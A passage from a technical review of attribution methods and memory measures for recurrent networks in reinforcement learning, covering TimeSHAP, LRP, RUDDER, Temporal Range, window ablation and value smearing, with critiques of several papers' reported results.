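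$$R_t=\sum_{Z\not\ni t}\frac{|Z|!\,(m-|Z|-1)!}{m!}\left[S(Z\cup\{t\})-S(Z)\right]$$

S(Z) is the network's output when only the steps in Z keep their original values. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapted an existing approximation of Shapley values to recurrent networks. It runs the network on sampled combinations of steps, replacing each missing step with the average feature values from the training data. It then fits a weighted linear model, S ≈ w₀ + Σ w_t z_t, in which z_t is 1 if step t is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight w_t is the score for step t.

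TimeSHAP changes the whole input sequence because the alternatives can't score past steps individually. Changing only the current input while the hidden state stays fixed gives earlier steps no credit, and treating the hidden state as an extra input gives the entire past a single score. Since the number of combinations doubles with every step, TimeSHAP also groups the oldest steps together when their joint importance falls below a threshold. This grouping wouldn't reduce the computation when explaining the turn at a T-Maze junction, because any group of the oldest steps includes the sign and would therefore stay above the threshold.

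These methods can disagree even about a very simple function. In a game from *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, an agent must pick up a Moneybag before any coins count, and receives all its reward at the end. Suppose that a network computes the final reward by multiplying a gate, which is 1 once the agent has the Moneybag and 0 otherwise, by the number of coins collected afterwards. For an episode with the Moneybag and three coins, the methods give these scores with a baseline of zero:

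| Method | Moneybag | Each coin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Removing one event at a time (occlusion) | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| LRP, half to the gate | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| LRP, everything to the signal | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The first two methods measure what would change if one event changed, so they count the interaction between the Moneybag and the coins twice. The others divide up the output of 3, but the last one gives no credit to one event, even though the reward would have been zero without it. A planted test can detect that omission, but it can't be used to choose between 3 and 1.5 for the Moneybag, because each value is correct under its method's definition.

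### A signal placed early, in the middle or late

In 2019, Ismail and colleagues planted a signal at known steps in random sequences so that they could check what an LSTM had learned separately from what its saliency showed. Each sequence had 100 features over 100 steps, all filled with random values of mean 0 and variance 1. They added 1 to a block of values in one class and subtracted 1 from the same block in the other. The block lay in steps 0 to 30, 30 to 70 or 70 to 100. The LSTM read the whole sequence before choosing between the two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time.

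They measured the overlap between the saliency R and the input with

$$J=\frac{\sum_i\min(|x_i|,R_i)}{\sum_i\max(|x_i|,R_i)}$$

The first measure compares the saliency with the size of every input value, including the noise, rather than with the planted block. Even a perfect map, with 1 inside the block and 0 outside, would score only about 0.23 if the block covered 30 per cent of the values. A second measure adds up the differences between the saliency and that perfect map, then divides the total by the size of the block. It gives 0 for the perfect map and 1 for a map of all zeros.

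| Network | Early: accuracy | Early: overlap | Middle: accuracy | Middle: overlap | Late: accuracy | Late: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4% | 0.000 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7% | 0.000 | 53.2% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.013 |
| LSTM, mean pooling | 99.9% | 0.007 | 100% | 0.038 | 99.9% | 0.033 |
| LSTM, self-attention | 100% | 0.048 | 100% | 0.048 | 100% | 0.045 |
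| LSTM, input-cell attention | 100% | 0.103 | 100% | 0.124 | 100% | 0.110 |

The standard LSTM's saliency maps were blank for early blocks, which Ismail and colleagues took as evidence that saliency vanishes over time. The blank maps may instead be correct, because the LSTM's accuracy was only 53.4 per cent and it had barely learned to use the early block.

The middle block is much stronger evidence, because here the network had learned the signal and the attribution missed it. Only the block distinguished the two classes, so an LSTM that was right 98.6 per cent of the time must have used at least part of it and remembered it through 30 steps of noise. Yet the overlap was 0.000, and the second measure was 1.003, slightly worse than a blank map. In a sample map from this dataset, the only visible saliency was in the last few steps, which contained only noise.

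The long chain of derivatives may not be the only cause of low scores. Mean pooling averages the hidden states from all 100 steps before the final layer, so even the first step has a short path to the output. Still, on early blocks, the network with mean pooling had an overlap of only 0.007, although it was 99.9 per cent accurate. Averaging also makes every derivative smaller, and both measures give small values low scores even when they are in the right places.

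Self-attention also combines the hidden states from all steps, but with learned weights. Input-cell attention, the remedy that Ismail and colleagues proposed, combines the inputs instead. If X_t is the matrix of all inputs up to step t, the network computes

$$A_t=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^{\top})\right),\qquad M_t=A_tX_t$$

Each row of A_t contains one weight per past step, and the weights in a row sum to 1. The LSTM receives M_t instead of the latest input alone, so every past input feeds directly into the current step. Whether these weights are themselves an explanation is a separate question. The overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12, compared with about 0.05 for self-attention. These values are low and the measure has a low maximum, but the second measure, which has no such limit, was still between 0.89 and 0.91. The improvement also came from keeping all the past inputs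 available, which a recurrent layer normally avoids.

Ismail and colleagues found a similar failure in networks trained on brain scans to tell which of two activities a person was performing. Each sequence had 38 steps of activity followed by 10 steps of rest. Networks trained on the rest steps alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70 per cent of the inputs in the top tenth by the LSTM's saliency came from those steps. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent, while removing the top tenth by the input-cell network's saliency lowered it by 6 per cent. The input-cell network's saliency therefore identified the inputs the LSTM used better than the LSTM's own saliency did.

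### More methods, and a change to training

The 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues extended the test to 70 synthetic datasets, ten attribution methods and several kinds of network. They reported results only for networks above 95 per cent accuracy, which avoids the ambiguity of the early blocks. They then replaced the highest-scoring inputs with fresh noise and measured how fast accuracy fell. For LSTMs, no method produced an accuracy curve clearly different from that of random scores.

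Across all the networks, the methods were better at finding the right steps than at finding the right features within a step. This is somewhat encouraging, because tracing a prediction to a past frame mainly requires finding the right step. Ismail and colleagues used this difference to design a correction called temporal saliency rescaling. It masks each step in turn and records how much the whole saliency map changes, does the same for the features, and multiplies the two scores. For a temporal convolutional network, which applies filters along the time axis and has no recurrent memory, the correction raised the combined precision and recall of gradient saliency from 0.331 to 0.399 on a fixed block and from 0.225 to 0.335 on a moving one. The correction requires many more runs of the saliency method.

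Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, changed the network's training instead of the attribution method. At each update, their procedure finds the inputs with the smallest gradients, replaces them with random values to make a masked copy X̃, and adds a penalty if the outputs for the two versions differ:

$$\mathcal{L}\left(f(X),y\right)+\lambda\,D_{KL}\left(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\right)$$

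The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and D_KL measures the difference between the two output distributions. The penalty pushes the network to ignore inputs with small gradients. The researchers repeated the test with early, middle and late blocks and reported that an LSTM trained this way no longer favoured late steps.

Their wider results are less favourable to LSTMs. The table gives the average precision and recall of two methods over ten datasets, with the values for random scores subtracted.

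| Network and method | Precision, normal training | Precision, guided | Recall, normal training | Recall, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.017 | 0.019 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| Convolutional, gradient | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| Convolutional, integrated gradients | 0.233 | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.210 |

For the LSTM, guided training improved recall, but precision stayed below random with both methods. Removing the preference for late steps therefore did not make the high scores trustworthy. Guided training also produces a different network, so it can't explain an already trained Q-network.

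### Passing relevance through the gates

Blocks of noise can show whether an attribution is in the right place, but not whether its size is right. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, by Arras and colleagues, tests both location and size with arithmetic. Each sequence contained up to 14 random numbers, two of them in a separate column, and an LSTM had to add those two or subtract the second from the first. The LSTM had one memory cell and 17 weights, and its mean squared error was below 0.0001, so a wrong attribution could not be explained by an inaccurate network. For subtraction, the correct score for the first number rises in step with that number, the score for the second falls as that number rises, and every other position scores zero.

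The tests used 50 trained networks for each task. On addition, gradient times input, occlusion, and LRP with all relevance assigned to the signal gave scores that correlated almost perfectly with the two numbers. LRP with half the relevance assigned to the gate reached correlations of only 0.29 and 0.51. Subtraction was harder because the network has to remember which number came first. Gradient times input still gave correlations of 0.98 and −0.99, and LRP with all relevance assigned to the signal also passed.

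Occlusion failed on subtraction, with only 25 per cent of its total score going to the two numbers that determined the answer. A likely reason is that it removed steps by setting them to zero. Every real step had a number in one of its two columns, so an all-zero step never occurred in training.

LRP's relevance scores also decay over time. In a simplified recurrence where the candidate content depends only on the current input, the relevance of an earlier input shrinks with the product of the forget gates, as the direct derivative does. Arras and colleagues found that LRP did worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells, perhaps because the gates had begun to store the numbers too.

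Their Moneybag game confirmed that gates can carry information of their own. They trained a modified LSTM to predict the final reward, and it learned to open an input gate once the agent had the Moneybag, so that later coins would count toward the prediction. The LRP rule that assigns all relevance to the signal gave the Moneybag none, as in the table above. Two other rules, which pass some relevance to the gate, did detect it, although they had failed the arithmetic tests. The right rule therefore depends on what the gates do in a particular network, which is part of what the explanation is meant to show.

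### How the methods rank now

More recent tests have not shown that one method is clearly best. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, planted four kinds of signal in sequences of 150 steps and compared gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. On a scale where random attributions score 0 and a perfect one scores 1, both gradient methods averaged about 0.3 and occlusion about 0.2, but the order changed with the signal. In one network, occlusion scored 0.68 on strong sine waves, against 0.36 for gradients and 0.26 for integrated gradients, but did worse than random on shifts in level. Both networks were convolutional, so these figures are not direct evidence of how the methods rank on LSTMs.

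The same experiment evaluated a test that researchers often use when they don't know which steps matter. They remove the highest-scoring steps and check whether the output changes more than when they remove the lowest-scoring ones. Baer and colleagues found that this test correlated poorly with the planted answers (between −0.18 and 0.29). They note that such disagreement can arise even when an attribution is faithful to the network. If the network recognizes a shift in level from the moment it begins, a faithful attribution may mark only that moment and miss most of the planted block.

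A shared benchmark might settle some of this, but Baer (2026) observes in *xaitimesynth* that each study still builds its data with planted signals from scratch. The *xaitimesynth* software generates such sequences, records where the signal is, and computes standard scores for how well an attribution locates it.

### RUDDER

These methods come closest to Q-learning in *RUDDER*, a technique for tasks in which the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) train an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward, or return, from its sequence of states and actions. They then analyse the prediction backwards to find which steps contributed to it, and move the reward to those steps. The agent learns from these earlier rewards instead of the late one.

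They considered integrated gradients and LRP for the backward analysis but preferred a simpler method. The LSTM predicts the final return at every step, and each step receives the change in that prediction:

$$\tilde r_t=\hat G_t-\hat G_{t-1}$$

If the prediction jumps from 0 to 100 when the agent picks up a key, the key gets an attribution of 100. The changes in the prediction add up to its final value.

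Because later inputs can change earlier contributions through a standard LSTM's gates, Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed simpler cells. The version for LRP fixes the forget gate at 1 and keeps all candidate content positive, so that contributions can't cancel. The candidate content depends only on the current input, and the gates only on the previous outputs of other cells. Negative biases limit how fast the memory fills up, and it starts each episode at zero. The cell is then just a running total, c_T = Σ i_t z_t, and each step's share of the relevance is

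$$R_t=\frac{i_t z_t}{\sum_{\tau}i_\tau z_\tau}\,R_{\text{output}}$$

This is close to the recurrent memory one might hope for, a stored sum in which each past input has a definite share. The standard LSTM does not store such a sum, and this version does so only because it cannot forget. The formula also assigns no credit to an event that acts through the input gate, like the Moneybag.

Even a perfect analysis of this LSTM would not explain the agent's Q-values, because the LSTM is a separate network used only to determine where the reward should go. In RUDDER's three artificial tasks, the agent chose its actions from a table of Q-values. On Atari games, it used a policy network trained by another method, proximal policy optimization.

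RUDDER also gives credit only to steps that change the LSTM's predicted return. If the agent in the T-Maze nearly always turns correctly, seeing the sign doesn't change its expected return, so the prediction stays the same and the sign gets no credit. The prediction changes only if the agent makes a wrong turn. The LSTM must remember the sign to detect the mistake, but RUDDER assigns the lost reward to the turn. This is useful for training, but it would not reveal which past observation determined the agent's choice.

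Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe a problem they call explaining away. If a later state contains the effect of an earlier action, the LSTM can predict the return from that state without using the action. To avoid this, they feed the LSTM the differences between consecutive states, so that each event appears only when it happens.

The artificial tasks had known causes. In one, only the first two of 20 moves affected the return, and RUDDER learned the task far faster than the alternatives. But the experiments measured how quickly the agent learned, not how accurately the LSTM assigned credit. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) compared RUDDER with a method that looks for causes directly, by counting how often each part of the state changes after each action. In the test task, one decision at the start determines the return 50 steps later. The counting method identified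 the correct causal structure in all 20 runs and needed 1,532 episodes on average to reach about 95 per cent correct decisions, against 3,327 for RUDDER. This comparison also measures learning speed, so it is only indirect evidence about RUDDER's attribution, and the counting method needs a small state that the agent can fully observe.

### From classifiers to Q-networks

An LSTM in a Q-network uses the same equations as an LSTM in a classifier, so its gradients can fail in the same way as in the middle-block result. Even when a Q-network behaves correctly, gradient saliency may not find the cause of its behaviour. The attribution formulas also apply to Q-networks once one chooses which number to explain. A Q-network gives an output at every step, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP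 to that case by explaining each output from the inputs up to that step.

Ismail's scores do not carry over to a DRQN, because the classifiers had a correct label for each complete sequence, whereas a DRQN learns from ten-step windows and from targets that depend on its own estimates. A DRQN may never learn to use an early signal, in which case its saliency for that signal should be blank. This may also have been true of the classifiers and the early blocks. The planted blocks also spread the same information over 30 or 40 steps, so a network could use a few steps and ignore the rest. In the T-Maze, all the information is in one step, which makes a wrong attribution easier to recognize.

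Removing a step is harder in the T-Maze than in the classifiers' data, where fresh noise is a natural replacement for a planted signal. Every T-Maze episode begins with Up or Down, and no neutral observation can replace that first sign. The training average that TimeSHAP uses would be almost entirely Corridor, and no episode starts with Corridor. Replacing Up with Down gives a valid history, but this compares the two signs rather than measuring the effect of having seen one.

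A direct test on a recurrent Q-network would need few resources. Researchers could train networks on T-Mazes of several lengths and keep those in which switching the sign reverses the action gap at the junction. A sound attribution method should give the sign the highest score for that gap at every maze length. It should also give the sign no credit in a network that has not learned to use it.

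## How far back trained agents look

Agents trained by reinforcement learning rarely come with a planted signal, so attributions are harder to check against a known answer. Researchers can still measure how strongly an agent's outputs respond to small changes in earlier observations, or delete those observations and see whether the agent does worse. Most of this work uses recurrent agents that output action probabilities instead of Q-values. Two recent studies apply gradient attribution to recurrent Q-networks, but neither includes an LSTM. The field has no standard procedure, and *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* argues that this leads researchers to misjudge what their agents can remember.

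### Saliency within a frame

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents with an LSTM layer of 256 units. They trained the agents with A3C, a method in which one network outputs both a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. To measure how much a region of the screen matters, they blur a small patch around pixel (i, j) of the current frame and record the change in the network's action scores π:

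$$S(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\left\|\pi(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1},I_t)-\pi(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1},I'_t)\right\|^2$$

Only the current frame changes, from I_t to I′_t. The earlier frames and the hidden state that the LSTM carries forward from them stay the same. The map therefore shows which parts of the current frame the agent is sensitive to, but not which earlier frames mattered.

Memory also makes these maps harder to interpret. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the opponent's predictable movements. But an agent that tracks the ball through its memory could produce the same map. The LSTM has already processed the ball in many clear frames,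 so blurring it in one frame removes little information.

Atrey and colleagues (2020) tested explanations based on saliency maps by making counterfactual changes to the game, and recommended using the maps to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) object in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the test doesn't work for recurrent agents, and that it compares the maps with human judgement instead of with what the network relied on. If the first objection is right, the test is weak evidence about LSTM agents either way.

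Shi and colleagues propose a method called TSCI, which trains a separate network to produce masks that highlight the parts of the observations behind an agent's decisions. The agents they explain were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly. The contribution of a set of features F is the extra error that results from leaving it out, added up over an episode with discounting:

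$$\Delta\varepsilon^{F}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\left(\varepsilon_t^{\text{without }F}-\varepsilon_t^{\text{with }F}\right)$$

The error ε_t measures how far the predicted action is from the best one, and can also include an error in the value estimate. A feature here is a series of values over the last m observations, so leaving it out removes the whole series. This score can show that the ball's recent path mattered, but not which of the m observations the agent needed.

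We can also estimate memory use without looking inside the network. *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) uses an agent's ordinary behaviour to estimate the mutual information between its history and its current action. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The estimate gives a lower bound on the memory capacity that any agent would need to behave that way. Because the bound applies to every possible implementation, it does not show what a particular network stores beyond that minimum.

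### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, address the question of time directly. Their measure reduces a network's sensitivity to past observations to one number, an average look-back in steps. Take a window of T steps in which the agent receives observations x₁ to x_T and produces an output vector y_s, such as its action scores, at each step s. The weight of observation x_t is the average size of its effect on all later outputs:

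$$w_t=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\left\|\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}\right\|$$

The size of each matrix of derivatives is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Temporal Range is then the average lag, weighted by w_t:

$$\hat\rho_T=\frac{\sum_{t} w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_{t} w_t}$$

Multiplying all the outputs by the same number or measuring the inputs in different units does not change the result, which makes networks easier to compare. If a network can't be differentiated, the researchers train a small recurrent network on the same task and measure that instead, but the result then describes the substitute.

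They justify the formula with axioms for a linear map with the single output Σ B_t x_t. One axiom sets the scale by requiring a score of k when the output depends only on the input k steps back. Another requires that when maps that depend on different steps are added, the score of the sum is an average of their scores, weighted by magnitude. Together, the axioms are meant to single out the average lag weighted by the norm of B_t.

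The averaging axiom needs correcting as printed because its weights depend only on the coefficients. For the map 2x_{T−1} + x_{T−5}, it gives 7/3 if we treat the 2 as a coefficient, but 3 if we treat it as part of the first map. If the weights also include the size of each map, the answer is 7/3 either way, which agrees with the final formula.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared an LSTM with three other recurrent networks. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is similar to the LSTM but simpler, with two gates and no separate cell. Long Expressive Memory (LEM) and LinOSS are newer designs for long sequences. They trained every network with PPO for ten million steps and computed Temporal Range over windows of 32 steps, so the highest possible score is 31. These networks output action scores rather than Q-values.

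In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and can see almost everything it needs. The "stateless" version hides the positions, and the noisy version also adds random errors to the observations. In Repeat First, the agent must recall an early value later in the episode. In Copy-k, it must output the observation from exactly k steps ago, so the required look-back is known. The table lists the Temporal Range for each task, with the average return on a scale from 0 to 1 in brackets.

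| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 (0.99) | 1.9 (1.00) | 9.6 (0.96) | 12.4 (0.91) |
| Stateless CartPole | 12.5 (0.89) | 4.4 (1.00) | 13.7 (0.93) | 12.5 (0.80) |
| Noisy stateless CartPole | 12.3 (0.53) | 9.8 (0.49) | 15.3 (0.41) | 14.2 (0.47) |
| Repeat First | 17.8 (0.54) | 3.7 (0.36) | 12.5 (1.00) | 21.2 (0.91) |
| Copy-1 | 10.6 (0.98) | 8.4 (0.98) | 12.3 (0.44) | 11.1 (0.85) |
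| Copy-3 | 12.1 (0.82) | 7.9 (0.95) | 17.3 (0.39) | 13.3 (0.46) |
| Copy-5 | 15.1 (0.46) | 10.5 (0.65) | 17.3 (0.33) | 14.7 (0.39) |
| Copy-10 | 16.6 (0.52) | 12.2 (0.47) | 15.9 (0.41) | 16.7 (0.51) |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues summarize these results too favourably. They write that Temporal Range stays small when the agent can see everything, but three of the four networks score between 9.6 and 12.4 on CartPole. At one point they put LEM's CartPole score at about 3, citing the table that gives 9.9. They also write that the measure grows with k. That is broadly true of LEM and LinOSS, but the GRU's score falls slightly from Copy-1 to Copy-3, and the LSTM's falls from Copy-3 to Copy-10.

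The LSTM's Copy-k scores are weak evidence anyway, because its returns were only 0.33 to 0.44. As with Ismail's early blocks, it may not have learned to use the right observation. The GRU on Copy-1 is a better test. It had a return of 0.98 on a task that required looking back one step, yet it scored 8.4.

### The score of a perfect copying policy

Most of that discrepancy comes from the definition. The axioms assume a single output at the end of the window, as does the paper's proof that a perfect Copy-k policy scores exactly k, which sets all earlier outputs to zero. In the experiments, the agent acts at every step and w_t averages over all later outputs, but the lag is still measured from x_t to the end of the window. The first observation's effect on the second output therefore counts as a lag of 31 steps, although the two are only one step apart.

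We can work out what a perfect Copy-k policy would score under the definition as applied, a calculation that the paper does not include. Each observation x_t affects only the output at step t + k, with the same strength every time. Its weight is therefore proportional to 1/(T − t) if that output falls inside the window, and zero otherwise. Multiplying each non-zero weight by its lag, T − t, gives 1, so the numerator is simply the number of such observations, T − k. The score is

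$$\hat\rho_T=\frac{T-k}{\sum_{j=k}^{T-1}1/j}$$

For k = 1, the denominator is the harmonic number H(T − 1), the sum of 1/j for j from 1 to T − 1. With T = 32, this is about 4.03, so a perfect Copy-1 policy scores 31 / 4.03, or about 7.7. Perfect policies for k = 3, 5 and 10 score 11.5, 13.9 and 18.4, respectively.

By this calculation, the GRU's 8.4 on Copy-1 is close to the score of a perfect policy. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report an average error of 7.4 steps for the GRU, and about 6.7 of those steps come from the formula. On CartPole, the LSTM scores 9.6 and LEM scores 9.9, and a policy that used only the observation from two steps back would also score 9.9. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues interpret scores of around 10 as evidence that these networks "genuinely rely on longer history" than the task requires, but much shorter look-backs can produce the same scores.

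If a policy's sensitivity to an observation depends only on the observation's age, its score is a weighted average of the Copy-k scores and so cannot be lower than 7.7. The formula leaves out the current observation, since the sum for w_t starts at the next step. An agent that relies almost entirely on what it sees now can therefore get the same score as one that relies entirely on the past. If the past has no effect, every weight is zero and the formula is undefined. The researchers then assign a score of zero, although their definition requires at least one non-zero weight.

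Their appendix repeats the measurements using each observation's largest effect instead of its average effect, which allows a partial check. If an observation always has its largest effect one step later, every weight is the same, and the score must be 16, the average of the lags from 1 to 31. The four networks scored 16.0 to 16.4 on CartPole and 15.5 to 16.0 on Copy-1. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute this clustering to the largest derivatives being similar across tasks, but the formula alone would produce it.

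The calculation does not account for every score. With the largest effect, perfect policies should score 17 on Copy-3 and 20.5 on Copy-10, but the GRU scored 15.9 on Copy-3 despite a return of 0.95. With the average effect, three of the GRU's scores (1.9, 3.7 and 4.4) are below the calculated minimum of 7.7. A network could produce these low scores if it were much more sensitive to observations near the end of the window than to earlier ones. The paper does not explain them, so we don't know whether this happened.

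Repeat First shows a different limitation of Temporal Range. The LSTM achieved a perfect return on this task, so it must have remembered the early value. If that value is the first observation in the window, a policy that depends on it alone should have a Temporal Range of 31, but the LSTM's was 12.5. The LSTM may also have been sensitive to many irrelevant observations, or it may have stored the value so reliably that small changes to the input no longer affected it. Temporal Range can't distinguish these explanations.

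An average look-back also doesn't show which observations mattered. A policy that uses only lags 1 and 21 can have the same average as one that uses only lag 11. Tracing a particular decision would require the weight on each lag, calculated for that decision's output alone.

### Window ablation

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used window ablation to check Temporal Range against behaviour. At every step, they discarded the agent's hidden state, rebuilt it from the last m observations, and let the agent act. They tried windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 observations. This test removes old observations completely, so it can detect a stored value that a derivative can miss because the value is insensitive to small changes.

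On Copy-k, the agent needs a window of k + 1 observations to see the one it must repeat. The table compares the shortest tested window that holds at least that many observations with the window that gave each network its highest return.

| Task | Smallest sufficient window tested | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Copy-3 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
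| Copy-5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copy-10 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

No network did best with a window that was too short, and on Copy-5 and Copy-10 all four did best with the shortest window that was long enough. These results match the known lags much better than the Temporal Range scores do. On CartPole, the two methods give conflicting results for the LSTM, which scored 9.6 on Temporal Range but achieved its best return with a window of one, containing only the current observation. The agent therefore didn't need the older observations it was sensitive to in order to play well, though it may still have used them when it had its full history.

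Other results are harder to explain. On Repeat First, LEM did best with a window of one, which can't contain an earlier value. Longer windows can also do worse than shorter ones, although they contain the same observations and more. On Copy-10, the LSTM's best return was 0.90 with a window of 16, but its average over all the windows was 0.23. Even if every window shorter than 16 had returned zero, at least one longer window must have returned about half the best return or less.

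Truncating an agent's history can lower its return by removing information and by giving the network a kind of history it didn't see in training. Suppose we rebuild an agent's hidden state halfway down the T-Maze corridor from the last five observations. The network then receives an episode that begins with Corridor, but every training episode began with Up or Down. It might make mistakes because it has lost the sign, or because it has never started from a zero hidden state in the middle of a corridor. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch is why truncating the history to one observation hurt performance on CartPole, although their table shows no harm there for the GRU or the LSTM.

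The effect depends on how the network was trained. Hausknecht and Stone's random updates start from a zero hidden state at arbitrary points in an episode, so their DRQN would have been trained on many truncated histories of up to ten steps. Within those ten steps, window ablation would be a fairer test of that network than of an agent that always carries its state forward from the start of the episode. Shapley values raise the same problem for every combination of missing steps, since each may be a history the agent has never encountered.

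Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then used Temporal Range to choose window lengths. They measured it on small LEM networks with 128 hidden units, added one step and rounded up. They ran larger networks, with 512 units, on windows of that length and about half that length. "Retention" is the return with the chosen window as a percentage of the baseline return, when the network carries its state forward continuously.

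| Task | Chosen window | Baseline | Return with chosen window | Return with half window | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy stateless CartPole | 14 | 0.474 | 0.953 | 0.637 | 201.1% |
| Copy-3 | 14 | 0.934 | 0.970 | 0.838 | 103.9% |
| Copy-10 | 18 | 0.561 | 0.979 | 0.052 | 174.1% |

They interpret this as evidence that the chosen windows preserve the network's normal performance. But performance changed greatly on two of the three tasks. A retention of 201 per cent needs an explanation, because a window contains only part of the information in the full history, and an agent that made the best use of its history could not improve by losing some of it.

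Old observations may have interfered with the agent's decisions, and rebuilding the hidden state may have removed the interference. In that case, the original agent did depend on the distant past, to its disadvantage, and the windowed agent is a poor guide to how the original made its choices. Alternatively, the two conditions may have differed in some other way. The baseline comes from training, when PPO picks actions partly at random, and the windowed runs may have used a different rule for picking actions. Evaluating the same network with its full history, under exactly the same conditions as the windowed runs, could separate these explanations.

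The half-window results don't show that the chosen windows were the shortest that would work either. On Copy-10, the half window has nine observations, two fewer than the task requires, so it would fail regardless of the Temporal Range. On Copy-3, it has seven, three more than required, and the agent still returned 0.838.

### Recurrent Q-networks trained to repeat what they saw

In *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids*, Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured derivatives in recurrent Q-networks on tasks where they knew which observations mattered. They used a refined form of DQN with four kinds of memory, all linear recurrent models. In these models, the hidden state usually changes by a linear rule, and a computer can process many time steps in parallel.

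In the Repeat Previous task, the reward depends only on the last ten observations. Morad and colleagues took the Q-value at the final step of an episode, which predicts only the immediate reward, and calculated its derivative with respect to every observation in the episode. Observations more than ten steps old should have had little or no effect on this Q-value, but it was sensitive to observations from across the whole episode. For the model called Fast and Forgetful Memory, the older observations accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the summed derivatives. Morad and colleagues describe this as a share of the Q-value, although the Q-value itself does not divide into such parts.

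Truncated training, in which the error signal stops at the edge of each ten-step segment, was suspected of making the networks' Q-values depend on observations from far outside the relevant ten steps. Networks trained on whole episodes generally learned faster and tended to generalize better, but their final Q-values still depended on those observations, so truncated training can't be the whole cause.

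On Repeat First, nearly all the sensitivity should fall on the first observation, but it was again spread over the episode. The researchers set aside one model that had performed very poorly with segmented training. For the other models, a person could not have relied on the derivatives to find the observation that determined the answer.

Derivatives should reflect the influence of old inputs on the memory more accurately in these linear models than in a DRQN's LSTM. An LSTM can settle into a stable state and become insensitive to the input it has stored, whereas in a purely linear memory the effect of a change is proportional to its size. Many of the linear models also lack gates that could learn to erase the memory when a particular observation arrives. The spread in their sensitivity may therefore not carry over to an LSTM.

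### Value smearing

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, tested a wider range of memories, including a GRU. They built ten games, each with one version that shows the full state and another that hides part of it. Both versions share underlying rules and an image format. In the fully visible version, the current image is enough to calculate the correct Q-values, so a correct attribution should assign no credit to earlier images.

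Their main experiments used PQN, a simplified form of deep Q-learning without a replay memory, and seven kinds of memory. They also gave each network a connection that bypasses the memory, so it could ignore the past when the current image was enough. To measure attribution, they added up the derivatives of all the Q-values at the end of a recorded trajectory and calculated the share due to each observation o_t:

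$$\delta(t)=\frac{\sum_a\left\|\partial Q_n(a)/\partial o_t\right\|_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_a\left\|\partial Q_n(a)/\partial o_i\right\|_1}$$

Here n is the last step, and the norm sums the absolute derivatives over all pixels. Wang and colleagues call the average of these shares over many trajectories the recall density. Averaging avoids the risk of picking a few striking examples. Unlike Temporal Range, the recall density concerns the output at a single step and includes the current observation, so for a network that ignores the past, the share is correctly 1 for the current image and 0 for the rest.

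None of the memories came close to that pattern. In every fully visible game, images from the first two-thirds of the trajectory had a significant effect on the final Q-values. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. They found it in networks whose returns had stabilized, so it was not just a temporary effect of training. It also appeared when they set the discount factor to zero, so that the Q-values predicted only the immediate reward. They found it again when they trained with DQN and a replay memory on three of the games.

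Memory can improve an agent's return despite smearing. In easy Breakout with a disappearing ball, networks with a linear recurrent unit (LRU) averaged a return of 0.49, while networks without memory averaged −0.01. When the ball stayed visible, the networks without memory did better, with 0.86 against 0.77. A network's return does not show how it uses its memory. Two of the memories averaged returns of 0.469 and 0.471 on the games with hidden information, but one lost 0.090 less than the other when information was hidden. Their returns were still similar because the one that lost less did worse in the fully visible games.

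Wang and colleagues describe smearing as assigning credit to irrelevant history. Earlier images in a fully visible game are redundant but still correlated with the current state, so a network can combine them with the current image and predict well, provided that new trajectories resemble those in training. The attribution to old images may then be faithful to what the network computes, even though a better network would ignore them.

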